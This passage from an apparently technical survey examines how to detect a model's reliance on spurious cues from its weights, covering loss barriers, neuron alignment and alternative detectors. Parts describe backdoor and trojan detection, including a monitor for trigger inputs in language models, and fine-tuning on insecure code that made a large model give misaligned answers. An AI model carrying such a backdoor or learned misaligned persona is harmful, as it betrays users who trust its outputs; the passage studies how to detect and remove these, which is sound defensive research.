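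More kinds of reference would reduce this risk, but the number of kinds grows quickly with the number of cues. A model may use or ignore each of k cues, which gives 2ᵏ combinations. Water, horizon and harbor give eight combinations, so five references for each would take 40 models. Ten cues give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for an auditor to cover, and the list would still omit any cue nobody had thought of.

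If nobody can label the references, clusters can still guide testing. A developer with a small budget could test one model from each cluster instead of two from the same cluster. But the clusters would not reveal how their models differ, and even a diagnostic set may not identify the difference, as was the case with the QQP models.

An unlabeled cluster may also not correspond to any particular heuristic. Juneja and colleagues' method divided even the RoBERTa models into two clusters, and an auditor without scores from a diagnostic set could mistake such a division for a difference in heuristics.

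### Computing cost

Juneja and colleagues needed 114 GPU-hours to compare 100 models. That is about 1.4 GPU-minutes a pair if they computed each of the 4,950 pairs once, or about half that per entry if they filled in the whole 100-by-100 table, with each pair in both directions. The 48 CoLA models took about 28 GPU-hours, or 1.5 GPU-minutes a pair if they computed each pair once.

At 1.4 minutes a pair, a detector with ten references would need about 14 minutes for each candidate. It would also need a one-time calibration on the 45 pairs of references, which would take a little over an hour. With 19 references of each kind, each candidate would take about 52 minutes and the calibration about 16 hours. These figures are for BERT on two older types of graphics card, so they would change with the hardware and model size.

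An auditor who has to train the reference models will use more compute on that than on the comparisons. Juneja and colleagues used around 500 GPU-hours to fine-tune 100 QQP models, or about five GPU-hours each. The auditor also can't choose which kind of model a run produces when that depends on chance. Only 12 of the 100 MNLI models fell in the smaller cluster, so an auditor who wanted five more like them would need about 42 runs on average, or roughly 210 GPU-hours if an MNLI run takes as long as a QQP run.

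### Error rates on new models

To use a detector, an auditor needs to know how often it misses cue-reliant models and how often it wrongly flags other models. These rates must be measured on held-out models, meaning models not used to choose the references or the threshold. Juneja and colleagues report correlations and the separation between clusters, which do not measure these error rates. No study appears to report held-out error rates for a detector based on loss barriers or convexity gaps.

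The published figures allow a rough estimate of how useful the correlation would be for a single model. From the means and spreads of the two MNLI clusters, the standard deviation of overlap accuracy across all 100 models is about 12 percentage points. If we predict a model's accuracy from its position between the clusters, with a correlation of 0.67, the typical error is

12.3 · √(1 − 0.67²) ≈ 9 percentage points

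Predicting the average for every model would give a typical error of 12 points, so the position helps, but not by much.

Cluster membership can also serve as a simple yes-or-no detector. Suppose a model counts as relying heavily on word overlap if it scores 16 percent or less on the overlap pairs, which is about the best score in the smaller cluster. All 12 models in that cluster qualify, along with an estimated nine in the larger one. A detector that flagged the smaller cluster would catch 12 of the 21, or 57 percent. It would have no false alarms, but only because we chose the cutoff after seeing the scores.

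Anyone could run a fairer test on the public BERT models by removing one model at a time, calibrating the detector on the other 99 and checking whether it classifies the removed model correctly. The test would still be small, so even if the detector caught all 21, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate would extend down to about 84 percent.

The most similar method with held-out scores detects trojans. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behavior that an attacker hides in a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Like reliance on a spurious cue, it can leave ordinary test accuracy unchanged. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on the weights of models labeled clean or poisoned. For models with a common origin, they first subtracted the weights of the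 original pretrained model. They then selected the 1,000 weights that individually best distinguished clean models from poisoned ones and fitted a logistic regression to them. The method does not measure barriers or run the models on any data.

The detector was tested in TrojAI, a US government research program that scores detectors on a separate set of models. The score, AUC, is the chance that the detector ranks a random poisoned model above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The main version scored between 0.89 and 1.00 in five rounds of the competition. In a sixth round, where the test models and their triggers differed from those in training, it scored 0.52.

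A good ranking also does not guarantee a good threshold. In the round where the AUC was 0.89, the detector's cross-entropy, which penalizes confident wrong answers, was 0.69, the same as if it had given every model a 50 percent chance of being poisoned. An auditor could not have relied on the detector's probabilities, even though its ranking was informative. A barrier-based detector might have the same problem even if its gaps separated the two kinds of model well.

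Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 labeled models. In an earlier round with about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, many detectors performed poorly. A detector based on barriers might need fewer, since it does not have to learn which of millions of weights matter, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Their detector sometimes scored well above 0.52 on unfamiliar triggers. Using small networks trained on clothing images, they fitted the detector to models with one trigger and tested it on models with another. It scored between 0.83 and 1.00 when they first sorted the weights to remove the effect of neuron order, and between 0.45 and 0.63 when they didn't. Some signs of a hidden behavior may therefore carry over to a trigger that none of the reference models has. It is unknown whether this is also true of spurious cues, because an attacker's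 trigger may leave different traces from a cue that a model picks up in ordinary training.

Other researchers have looked for the effects of skewed training data. In *IFBiD*, Serna, DeAlcala and colleagues (2021) generated 36,000 biased models that classify colored digits and 48,000 that classify faces by gender to develop a detector that examines only the weights. In *Unraveling Machine Behavior by Multi-Level Bias Analysis and Detection*, Serna, Morales and Fierrez (2026) extended the work to more than 127,000 models and varied the severity of the bias. Detection became steadily less reliable as the training data approached balance. A barrier-based detector may likewise do worst on weak natural cues. In that case, reference models trained with a strong planted cue would make it look more accurate than it is.

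## What changes when the candidate and the references were trained independently?

An auditor has to align independently trained models before comparing them, and any barrier that remains may only mean the alignment failed. Since 2025, better alignment methods have removed most or all of the barrier between some small transformers. No study appears to have tested whether these methods would leave a barrier between models that rely on different cues.

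### Why a shared starting point helps

Two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint start with identical neurons in identical positions. Fine-tuning usually changes each neuron only a little, so the average of the two versions of neuron 17 still behaves roughly like the original. In separately trained networks, neuron 17 might respond to wheels in one and to fur in the other, and the average may respond to neither.

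Averaging unrelated weights also makes them smaller. If two weights are independent and each has variance v, their average has variance v/2, so its typical size is about 71 percent of theirs. In a plain network with ten layers, the signal could shrink to 0.71¹⁰, or about 3 percent, of its normal strength, though layers that rescale their inputs counteract this.

The shared starting point can be a partly trained model. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) note in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* that loss often stays low along a straight line between models copied from one network after a few passes through the data and then trained separately. They warn that researchers sometimes mistake such copies for independently trained models. For example, one early demonstration of low-loss curves on ImageNet used two classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained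 model.

Models that share their early training may still be more separate than the loss alone indicates. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, studied image classifiers that shared the first part of their training. As the shared part grew longer, the loss barrier on the path between the models disappeared before the rise in curvature did, where curvature is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move off that path. Training noise tends to push a model out of sharply curved regions, so it may keep two models apart even when there is no loss barrier between them. A detector that measures only loss would place them in the same basin.

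### Matching neurons by their activations

Activation matching pairs up neurons that respond to the same inputs. For each hidden layer, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record how strongly each neuron in the layer responds to each input.
2. For every neuron i in the first network and every neuron j in the second, compute a similarity Cᵢⱼ between their responses, such as the correlation.
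3. Find the one-to-one matching π with the largest total similarity, Σᵢ C(i, π(i)).
4. Reorder the second network's neurons accordingly, moving each neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together.

In matrix form, the last step is

W₁′ = P·W₁, b₁′ = P·b₁, W₂′ = W₂·Pᵀ

where W₁ and b₁ are the layer's incoming weights and biases, W₂ holds its outgoing weights, and P is the matrix that reorders the neurons. The network's function stays the same because Pᵀ undoes P. After doing this for every layer, the auditor can interpolate.

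The two-neuron network from the first section shows the effect. It returns its input unchanged, and its copy has the same neurons in the opposite order. On the inputs 3 and −3, the neurons respond like this:

| Neuron | Incoming and outgoing weight | Response to 3 | Response to −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, neuron 1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Original, neuron 2 | −1, −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Copy, neuron 1 | −1, −1 | 0 | 3 |
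| Copy, neuron 2 | 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |

The similarity here is the sum of the products of the responses. Matching the neurons in their current order gives a total of 0, while swapping them gives 9 + 9 = 18, so the procedure swaps them. Before the swap, every weight at the midpoint was 0 and the barrier was 9. After the swap, each weight at the midpoint is the average of two equal numbers, so the averaged network returns the correct outputs, 3 and −3, and the barrier is 0.

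An algorithm can find the best matching for a layer of n neurons in about n³ steps, without trying every order. But the matching with the most similar responses may not have the lowest barrier. Neurons also rarely have exact counterparts in the other network, and one network may use two neurons for a job that the other does with one.

Weight matching compares the neurons' weights instead of their responses, so it needs no data. But reordering one layer changes the best order for the next. Finding the best orders for all layers at once is computationally intractable in general, so the usual algorithm improves one layer at a time and may not find the best match.

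### What a remaining barrier can mean

The barrier that matters for detection is the smallest one that any harmless rearrangement can achieve:

B*(θ₁, θ₂) = the smallest value, over all π that leave the function unchanged, of B(θ₁, π(θ₂))

An alignment method tries only some of these rearrangements, so the barrier it leaves is at least as large as B*. If the measured barrier is low, the models are linearly connected after alignment. If it is high, a better alignment might still connect them.

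*Functional Equivalence in Attention* gives two reasons why it is hard to rule out that a better match between two models would remove the barrier between them. Nobody has a complete list of the rearrangements that leave a deep model's function unchanged, and even with one, there is generally no way to certify that a given match is the best. This is a serious problem for a detector, because Lubana and colleagues' conjecture would let an auditor infer different mechanisms from a barrier only if it survives every reordering. The auditor can confirm that two models are connected, but can't confirm that a barrier meets this condition.

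A weak search for curved paths can suggest a barrier between two models even when a low-loss path exists. Tian and colleagues ran an earlier search method four times on image classifiers. The highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with about 0.01 for a trained model and 2.3 for an untrained one. They then developed a method that moves one layer at a time and retrains briefly after each step. The loss on its paths between ResNet-18 models never exceeded 0.006.

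The same-cue pairs that set the detector's threshold can also serve as controls for telling a different cue from a failed alignment. The auditor aligns them in the same way as the mixed pairs and compares the barriers:

| Same-cue pairs | Mixed pairs | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Low barrier | High barrier | Alignment works for these models, and the barrier probably reflects the cue |
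| High barrier | High barrier | The barrier may come from failed alignment, so it is poor evidence of a different cue |
| Low barrier | Low barrier | This method does not detect this cue |

The controls should include pairs of models that rely on the cue and pairs that don't, because alignment might work for only one kind. All the models should have the same training settings apart from the cue. Even if alignment works on these controls, it could fail for a candidate whose developer used a different width, training schedule or optimizer.

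Activation matching could also fail because of the data used for it. In limited trials, Lubana and colleagues noticed no difference between matching on images with and without the cue, but either choice could cause errors. On clean images, a neuron that responds only to the planted box does not activate, so there are no responses to match it by. On images with the box, a neuron that detects the box marking airplanes and one that detects airplanes by shape respond to the same images, so the method might pair them. An auditor could find out whether this matters in practice by matching controls on their own data.

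### Transformers need more than reordering

Two transformers, the architecture behind BERT and most language models, can compute the same function even when their weights differ by more than the order of their neurons. An attention head computes how much one word should draw on another by multiplying a "query" computed from the first word by a "key" computed from the second. In a head with one query weight and one key weight, the values 1 and 6 work as well as 6 and 1, because only their product matters. But averaging the two versions gives 3.5 and 3.5, whose product is 12.25 instead of 6. Reordering can't fix this, because the head has only one weight of each kind.

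In a full head, the weights are matrices, and any invertible matrix U gives an equivalent head:

W_Q → W_Q·Uᵀ, W_K → W_K·U⁻¹

Another pair of matrices in each head has the same freedom. Juneja and colleagues found no reordering within BERT's attention heads, but their search therefore covered only a small part of this freedom. This limit matters little for models with a shared origin, but separately trained models could differ by a large change of this kind.

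In many transformers, one can also rotate the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, and adjust all the surrounding weights so that the output stays the same. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) included these rotations in their alignment in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. They trained small image transformers (ViTs) from different random seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two six-layer GPT-2-style language models on a collection of books. The table gives the loss barriers that remained after alignment.

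| Alignment | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching starts from the weight-matching result and then adjusts the alignment to lower the loss of networks near the middle of the line. Most of its improvement came from small corrections to the rotation, while the order of heads and neurons hardly changed.

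For the ViTs, the last row shows that the barriers in the other rows were alignment failures. An auditor using activation matching would have measured a barrier of 1.27 on CIFAR-10. That is large for a task where random guessing gives a loss of 2.30, and the auditor could easily have mistaken it for a difference in cues. For the language models, a barrier of 0.41 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next word falls by about a third. If the two models rely on the same cues, a detector with a threshold below 0.41 would raise a false alarm for this pair.

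Learned matching could also hide a real difference. It searches for the alignment with the lowest loss between the models, which is nearly the quantity that the detector measures. The rotations and reorderings don't change what either model does, but a flexible enough search might connect models that rely on different cues. Theus and colleagues trained each pair on the same data, so their zero barriers show that false alarms are avoidable, but not whether the detector would still catch a model that relies on a spurious cue. Testing pairs in which only one model relies on a planted cue would answer this. Theus and colleagues also tried "soft" matches that blend several neurons. These preserve the function only approximately, so an auditor who used them might be testing a slightly altered version of the candidate.

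*Functional Equivalence in Attention* tests two steps for aligning attention layers, matching the order of the heads and then aligning the inside of each head. In pairs of six-layer models where only the first attention layer was reinitialized and retrained, the first step alone left 62 to 91 percent of the unaligned loss barrier, and both steps together left about 7 to 12 percent. Because the rest of each pair was identical, this is a much easier problem than an auditor would face with an independently trained candidate.

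When every layer had new random weights, straight low-loss paths appeared only on small datasets. They did not appear on ImageNet or on three large text datasets, even after extensive searches over seeds and the order of attention heads. According to the paper, larger models and datasets may produce a loss landscape too complex for such paths. Alternatively, the alignment may have been incomplete, since the method does not appear to include the residual-stream rotation that helped Theus and colleagues so much. Until someone resolves this, a barrier between large, independently trained transformers is weak evidence that they rely on different cues.

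The way a transformer represents word positions also affects the search. Many recent language models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions in the text, so most choices of U would no longer cancel out. For a head with 64 dimensions, the remaining choices have 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096. This leaves fewer ways for equivalent models to differ in their weights, but rotary encoding did not prevent the failures on large datasets.

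### Mixture-of-experts models

Some transformers replace parts of their layers with several small networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes. The experts have no natural order, so alignment must first match whole experts and then the neurons inside them. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) match experts by either their gate weights or their internal weights.

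With four experts, there are only 24 possible orders, so the researchers could compare the chosen order with all the others. The chosen order ranked between second and fifth on average, but its barrier was nearly as low as the best one. The difference was at most about 3 percent of the gap between the best order and no alignment. A poor order could leave the barrier almost as high as it was with no alignment. An auditor could also check every order for a layer with four experts, but not for one with 16, which has about 21 trillion orders.

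In image transformers with two to six layers, the full procedure reduced the barrier on CIFAR-10 to about 4 to 11 percent of its unaligned value. Here too, the two models shared everything except the inserted expert layer, which was trained anew from new random weights. Tran and colleagues therefore describe a step that an auditor would need to align such models, but they don't estimate the barrier between fully independent ones.

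Models that use only a few experts for each input could cause another kind of false alarm. An expert may behave arbitrarily on inputs that the gate never sends to it. A gate made by averaging two others could send inputs to experts that never handled them in either original model. The loss could then rise even if both models gave the same answers for the same reasons.

### Can a different optimizer cause a barrier?

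An optimizer is the rule that turns errors into weight changes during training. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, the standard choice for large models, with the newer Muon. They trained small GPT-2 models on five text datasets and aligned the models using a method based on that of Theus and colleagues.

| Pair | Barrier on the straight line | Barrier on a path with one bend |
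|---|---|---|
| AdamW and AdamW | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Muon and Muon | 0.18 to 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

Even when both models were trained with the same optimizer on the same data, a barrier remained on the straight line between them on every dataset. A threshold for independently trained models would have to allow for this. Bending the path removes most of the barrier, but it would not make a better detector, because bent and curved paths with low barriers also connect models that rely on different cues.

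The loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 along a bent path between an AdamW model and a Muon model. It was at most about 0.06 above the line joining the endpoint losses, similar to the figures for pairs with the same optimizer. This suggests that the optimizer alone does not separate these models in general. But a detector uses straight lines, and the bent path doesn't show how high the barrier on the straight line would be.

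Zhang and colleagues also construct a case where the optimizer provably does separate the solutions. The network has two hidden neurons. Its training inputs come in opposite pairs, x and −x, and the correct output is always 1. Each neuron can respond to only one member of a pair, so the two neurons must divide the inputs between them. To change this division, a neuron has to stop responding to one member of a pair before it starts responding to the other. In between, the other neuron responds to at most one of the two inputs, so the network outputs 0 instead of 1 for at least one of them. Any path between two divisions, straight or curved, therefore reaches a squared-error loss of at least ½.

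The two optimizers can favor different divisions because they limit the weights differently. In the idealized analysis, AdamW limits the largest individual weight, while Muon limits how much a weight matrix can stretch its input. From the weights in the construction, one can work out the functions that the two networks compute:

AdamW: f(x) = |x₁ + x₂ + ... + x_d|
Muon: f(x) = L·|x₁|

Here x₁ to x_d are the input's features and L is a constant. Both networks output 1 for every training input, but one uses all the features and the other uses only the first. The choice of optimizer led the networks to rely on different features, so the barrier in this example reflects the kind of difference a detector should find.

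If the references were badly chosen, a detector could pick up differences between optimizers instead of reliance on the cue. Suppose all the cue-reliant references were trained with AdamW and all the others with Muon. Their weights would differ visibly whether or not the cue mattered, because AdamW tends to produce weight matrices with a few dominant directions and Muon produces more even ones. An auditor should train both kinds of reference with the candidate's optimizer. If that optimizer is unknown, the controls should include same-cue pairs trained with different optimizers.

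### Peaks between aligned models

Kiss and colleagues also tested whether the small rises in accuracy near the ends of the line require an aligned model. One tenth of the way toward an unaligned model, accuracy fell by 0.07 percentage points, and steps toward random points in weight space barely changed it. The gain therefore depends on moving toward another trained model with matching neurons.

Any effect on the convexity gap may be larger for a compressed model. When Kiss and colleagues removed 95 percent of the weights, the gain in accuracy grew from about 0.18 to about 1.5 percentage points. If the candidate is compressed, an auditor should therefore compress the control pairs in the same way. Otherwise, the auditor might mistake a gap widened by compression for evidence of a different cue.

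### Models with different architectures

Interpolation needs a counterpart for every weight, so it cannot directly compare a 12-layer network with a 24-layer one, or a ResNet with a transformer. Reordering and rotating the weights doesn't solve this because it can't add missing layers.

Theus and colleagues relax the requirement for transformers that differ only in width. Their method places the narrower model's residual stream inside a wider one without changing the function it computes. They used it to compare ViTs with residual streams of width 256 and 512. The loss still rose near the smaller model, and they obtained a low-loss path only by keeping the interpolation closer to the larger one. A detector that measures the whole line would have found a barrier between these two models.

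To know how large a barrier to expect, an auditor would therefore need pairs of models that rely on the same cue and differ in width as much as the candidate and the reference do. For a candidate with a different depth or type of layer, the auditor would have to train new references.

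## What else can reveal a spurious cue without out-of-distribution data?

Several methods look for spurious cues without comparing the candidate to labeled reference models. If the training data contain examples where the cue points to the wrong label, checking the model on them is usually simpler and more direct than measuring barriers. If the cue always agrees with the label, the few methods that still work use knowledge from outside the training data.

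### Directions in the change made by fine-tuning

When a developer fine-tunes a public model, an auditor can subtract the original weights from the new ones to get the change, ΔW. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for a spurious cue in this difference. They use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a simple matrix to add to each of them. A singular value decomposition splits each such matrix into parts, with the strongest first:

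ΔW = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each part responds to one direction v in the layer's input and writes one direction u to the layer's output, with strength σ. The method treats the part with the largest σ in each layer as the spurious factor.

One of their examples, a dataset of insecure code, shows why this might work. The dataset teaches a model to write vulnerable programs, but every sample also has the style of a malicious programmer. The task includes database attacks, memory errors and passwords left in the code, so the weight updates that teach it spread over many directions. The updates that teach the malicious persona add up along one direction because the persona is the same throughout. They are also large, because the original model gave this persona a low probability in response to ordinary coding requests.

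The theorem behind the method assumes a consistent cue, a varied task and a correlation that surprises the original model. It then guarantees that

|u₁·u_S| · |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2·‖μ_T‖ / (ᾱ_S·√r_T) − (a noise term that shrinks with more data)

Here u_S and v_S are the cue's true directions, and a left-hand side of 1 means a perfect match. ‖μ_T‖ is the size of the average task update, ᾱ_S is the average size of the cue's update, and r_T is the number of directions over which the task spreads. Suppose r_T is 16 and we ignore the noise. If the cue's update is ten times as large as the task's, the match is at least 0.95. If it is a quarter as large, the bound is −1, which is uninformative.

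The guarantee can therefore fail when the original model already associates the cue with the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this a strength because the method should not flag a natural correlation, but it may be a serious gap for an auditor. A model pretrained on ordinary photographs has probably already linked boats with water, so fine-tuning on more such photographs would cause little surprise, even though the resulting classifier could still fail on a boat in a dry dock.

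Gilligan-Lee and colleagues test the identified direction by retraining the model while blocking updates along it. After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, a model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to 4.0 percent of general questions, excluding incoherent answers. Blocking the direction reduced this rate to zero and lowered the coding score from 93.9 to 92.3 percent. When they instead blocked a direction found from labeled answers, the rate was 3.3 percent after two passes through the data. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, their method reduced misaligned answers from 2.7 to 0.5 percent. In another trained on mostly right-leaning financial posts, it more than halved the political drift on other topics.

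These results suggest that the direction contains much of the unwanted factor, but an auditor still has to inspect and interpret the direction to identify that factor. The researchers also chose datasets that plausibly satisfy their assumptions, and a simple classification task might not be varied enough to meet them.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) earlier used the same kind of difference to monitor a model in use. Its method takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer, records how closely the model's activations normally align with them, and flags any input whose alignment falls outside the normal range. Across nine backdoor setups, it caught 93 to 100 percent of the inputs with a trigger and falsely flagged fewer than 1 percent of harmless inputs. When the method used the model's weights without subtracting the base model's, detection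 ranged from perfect to nearly random.

The monitor is probably less suited to spurious cues than to secret triggers, which are rare in normal use. A cue such as water appears in most pictures of boats, so its effect would be part of the normal range.

### What the classifier head draws on

Many image classifiers first turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then apply a linear head with one weight vector per class. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) compares these vectors with those of a second head that predicts metadata. In fetal ultrasound, the main task is to recognize whether an image shows the head, abdomen, femur or thorax, and a possible spurious cue is the scanner model. The procedure has four steps:

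1. Freeze the network that produces the embeddings and train a new head to predict the scanner from them.
2. Project the weight vectors of both heads onto the main directions in which the embeddings vary, keeping at least 50 directions and 99 percent of the variance.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each body part's vector and each scanner's vector.
4. Compare the results with similarities between heads for unrelated tasks, which cluster narrowly around zero.

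This comparison can separate information that a model contains from information that it uses. The new head identified the scanner well, with an AUC of 0.91, but its vectors had little similarity to those for the body parts, so the original classifier seemed to rely little on the scanner information in its embeddings.

To check that the method could detect reliance, the researchers built a dataset in which about 70 percent of the images of each body part came from one scanner. The similarities rose for an ordinary classifier, and much more for a network trained to predict the body part and the metadata together. They stayed near zero when the data were balanced. Accuracy was similar whether or not the data were balanced, so it would not have revealed the difference.

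High similarity does not show the direction of the dependence, as the paper acknowledges. The main head may use traces of the scanner to recognize the body part, or the scanner head may use the body part to guess the scanner. If each body part were imaged on its own scanner, the two heads would have the same task on that data, and their vectors would match even if the classifier relied entirely on anatomy.

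The metadata head must also predict well for the comparison to be meaningful. In a model that predicts premature birth, the vectors for birth weight were very similar to those for the main task. But the metadata head could barely predict birth weight, so the paper disregards this result.

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, replace metadata labels with words. Their method, BEE, uses a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same embedding space. They start each class's weight vector at the embedding of the class name and train the head on labeled images. They then collect words and phrases from automatic captions of the training images, remove those related to the classes themselves, and score each remaining concept c for class k:

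s = w_k·c − (the smallest value of w_j·c over all classes j)

The subtraction lowers the score of concepts that fit every class. If "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to the class "fire truck" and 0.05 to the class it fits least, its score is 0.25. If "daytime" has similarities of 0.28 and 0.26, its score is only 0.02.

BEE identified firemen as a cue for fire trucks in a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. To confirm this, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl alone and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The model recognized every peafowl in the first set but only 5.3 percent in the second, where it predicted "fire truck" 93.4 percent of the time. BEE did not need these out-of-distribution pictures to find the cue.

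BEE can only find cues that appear in the captions and pass the filter. A caption would probably not mention a scanner artifact or a 3-by-3-pixel box. The score also uses the final weights, not their change during training, so it does not show whether training created the link between firemen and fire trucks or CLIP already placed them close together. An auditor who only cares about the finished model may not need to know which.

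### Concept circuits in vision transformers

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for cues throughout the network. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of a vision transformer's computation using features that are mostly inactive. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as wheels or fur. The transcoder's weights give a connection strength w from each feature s to each later feature t, and these connections form a concept circuit.

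A large weight can be misleading if the two features are rarely active together. Chen, Li and Peng therefore multiply it by the frequency with which both are active:

ŵ(s→t) = P(s and t are both active) · w(s→t)

They tested this by disabling the ten most important concepts for each of 50 classes. In CLIP, mean accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22. It fell only to 0.48 when they chose the concepts by weights alone, and to 0.50 when they chose them by frequencies alone. The method therefore depends on data as well as weights.

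One way to find spurious cues is to look for concepts that strongly affect a class's main concept but rarely appear with it. This method found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Both findings agree with earlier work, but two examples are too few to show how often the method is right. A person also has to interpret the concepts, and the transcoder reflects the transformer's attention layers only indirectly.

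The method's definition of a causal concept can also include spurious cues. If water appears in almost every picture of a boat, the method would classify it as causal, because it both affects the prediction and often appears with the class. Chen, Li and Peng combine images from three datasets to avoid the bias of any one of them, but this helps only if some of those images are counterexamples that show the class without the cue.

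In another experiment with concept circuits, on Waterbirds, disabling background concepts raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 0.48 to 0.71 and lowered accuracy on landbirds on land from 0.98 to 0.95. This is evidence that the method can remove a known cue. The experiment didn't test whether it can discover an unknown one, because the concepts were found by comparing images with known land and water backgrounds.

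### Classifiers trained on labeled models

An auditor could also train a classifier that takes other models as input, like the weight-based trojan detector that Huster and colleagues built. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for backdoors, because they can create as many labeled models as they need by planting the triggers themselves.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained many small models, some clean and some backdoored with a wide range of triggers. They ran the same ten inputs through every model and trained a classifier on the outputs to tell the two kinds apart, adjusting the inputs during training to make them more informative. The classifier's average AUC was 0.97. An auditor would have to train the labeled models first, but could then use this method with query access alone, which is not enough for interpolation.

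Classifiers that take a network's weights as input can be less consistent. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, tested whether they could distinguish small recurrent networks (4,364 weights each) that imitated simple machines from ones that also had a backdoor. With 800 networks of each kind for training, the best classifier reached 100 percent accuracy for one machine but only 55 percent for another, where guessing would give 50. The architecture and type of backdoor were the same for both machines, so success on one task does not ensure success on a similar one.

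In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examine only a classifier's final layer. They compute several measures of unusual weights and biases and compare them with the values expected in a clean model. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers, they detected 97.17 percent, with false alarms on 0.95 percent of clean models. The scan takes about a millisecond and uses no images.

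### How far does a backdoor resemble a learned cue?

A backdoor trigger usually has to overrule the rest of the image, while a natural cue usually agrees with it. Yu and colleagues describe what an attacker needs in order for the target class t to beat another class j:

(w_t − w_j)·f(x) + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) > Δ

Here f(x) is the embedding of the clean image, δ is the change caused by the trigger, w and b are the head's weights and biases, and Δ is the required margin. Suppose an attacker wants a sticker to make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If the clean image contributes −6 and the margin is 2, the sticker and the biases must together contribute more than 8. Training must change the head or the embeddings enough to achieve this, which is why the final layer often looks unusual.

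A boat on water does not require such a change. If the boat's shape already contributes 3, the model exceeds the same margin without using the water. The model may still learn to use the water, but it doesn't need to give it enough weight to override a different object, so the effect on the final layer could be much smaller.

The planted boxes in Lubana and colleagues' experiments fall between the two cases, because they indicated the same class as the photograph during training but could later determine the model's prediction when the two conflicted. A backdoor detector might detect a cue this strong, but an auditor could not estimate how likely that is from the detector's success rate on real backdoors.

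It is also harder to collect clean models for comparison. A developer can usually remove a trigger by training on data without it. But if nearly all available pictures of boats contain water, every model trained on them may use water as a cue to some extent, and a classifier would have no clear examples of models that don't.

### Counterexamples already in the training data

Training data often contain a few counterexamples, even when a cue predicts the label well. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use them to test text classifiers as follows:

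1. Show a language model training examples without their labels and ask it to propose surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, such as a check for the word "never" in the hypothesis.
2. Keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. Find the examples where a pattern is present but the label is not the one it predicts. If the classifier chooses the predicted label more often here than when the pattern is absent, the pattern passes the screening.
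4. Have a language model edit examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct answer, and measure whether the classifier's probability for the predicted label falls.

The third step, counterexample screening, requires only the candidate and its labeled training data. The fourth checks whether the pattern itself causes the errors. For example, a classifier that fails on pairs with high word overlap might be failing because those pairs also tend to be long.

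On MNLI, the procedure found ten patterns, including three versions of word overlap. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, with the same results for three training seeds. Statistics about the training data alone would have suggested that the models relied on one pattern that was strongly associated with the contradiction label, but neither model did.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to train models that rely on them less. The best method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 percentage points, to 65.0 percent, and RoBERTa's by 4.1 points. This is some evidence that the patterns matter outside the training distribution, though the size of the gain also depends on the training method.

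The main limitation is that a person or a language model must be able to write the cue as a simple program, which excludes many differences in topic or style. The edits can also change more than the intended pattern, and the procedure often removes several patterns at once, so it can overstate the effect of each one. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct answer.

A few counterexamples in the training data may be enough to reveal a spurious cue. Of the 261 MNLI training pairs that contradict the strict overlap rule, 128 lack the negation pattern that offers a second shortcut. If a model wrongly predicted entailment for 20 percent of these 128 pairs and for 10 percent of comparable pairs without the overlap, the difference would be nearly four standard errors. But the model was trained on these pairs and may have memorized some of the answers, which would hide its reliance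 on the cue.

### Sensitivity to blur after training

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tries to find training images that contradict the spurious cue and that the model has memorized. The method runs the trained classifier on each training image and on a blurred copy, and flags the image if the prediction changes. Kumar reasons that the model can use one simple rule for images that follow the cue, and this rule should still work after blurring. The model has to learn the counterexamples one by one, so its predictions on them should be less stable.

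Kumar tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds:

| Training images | Number | Share flagged |
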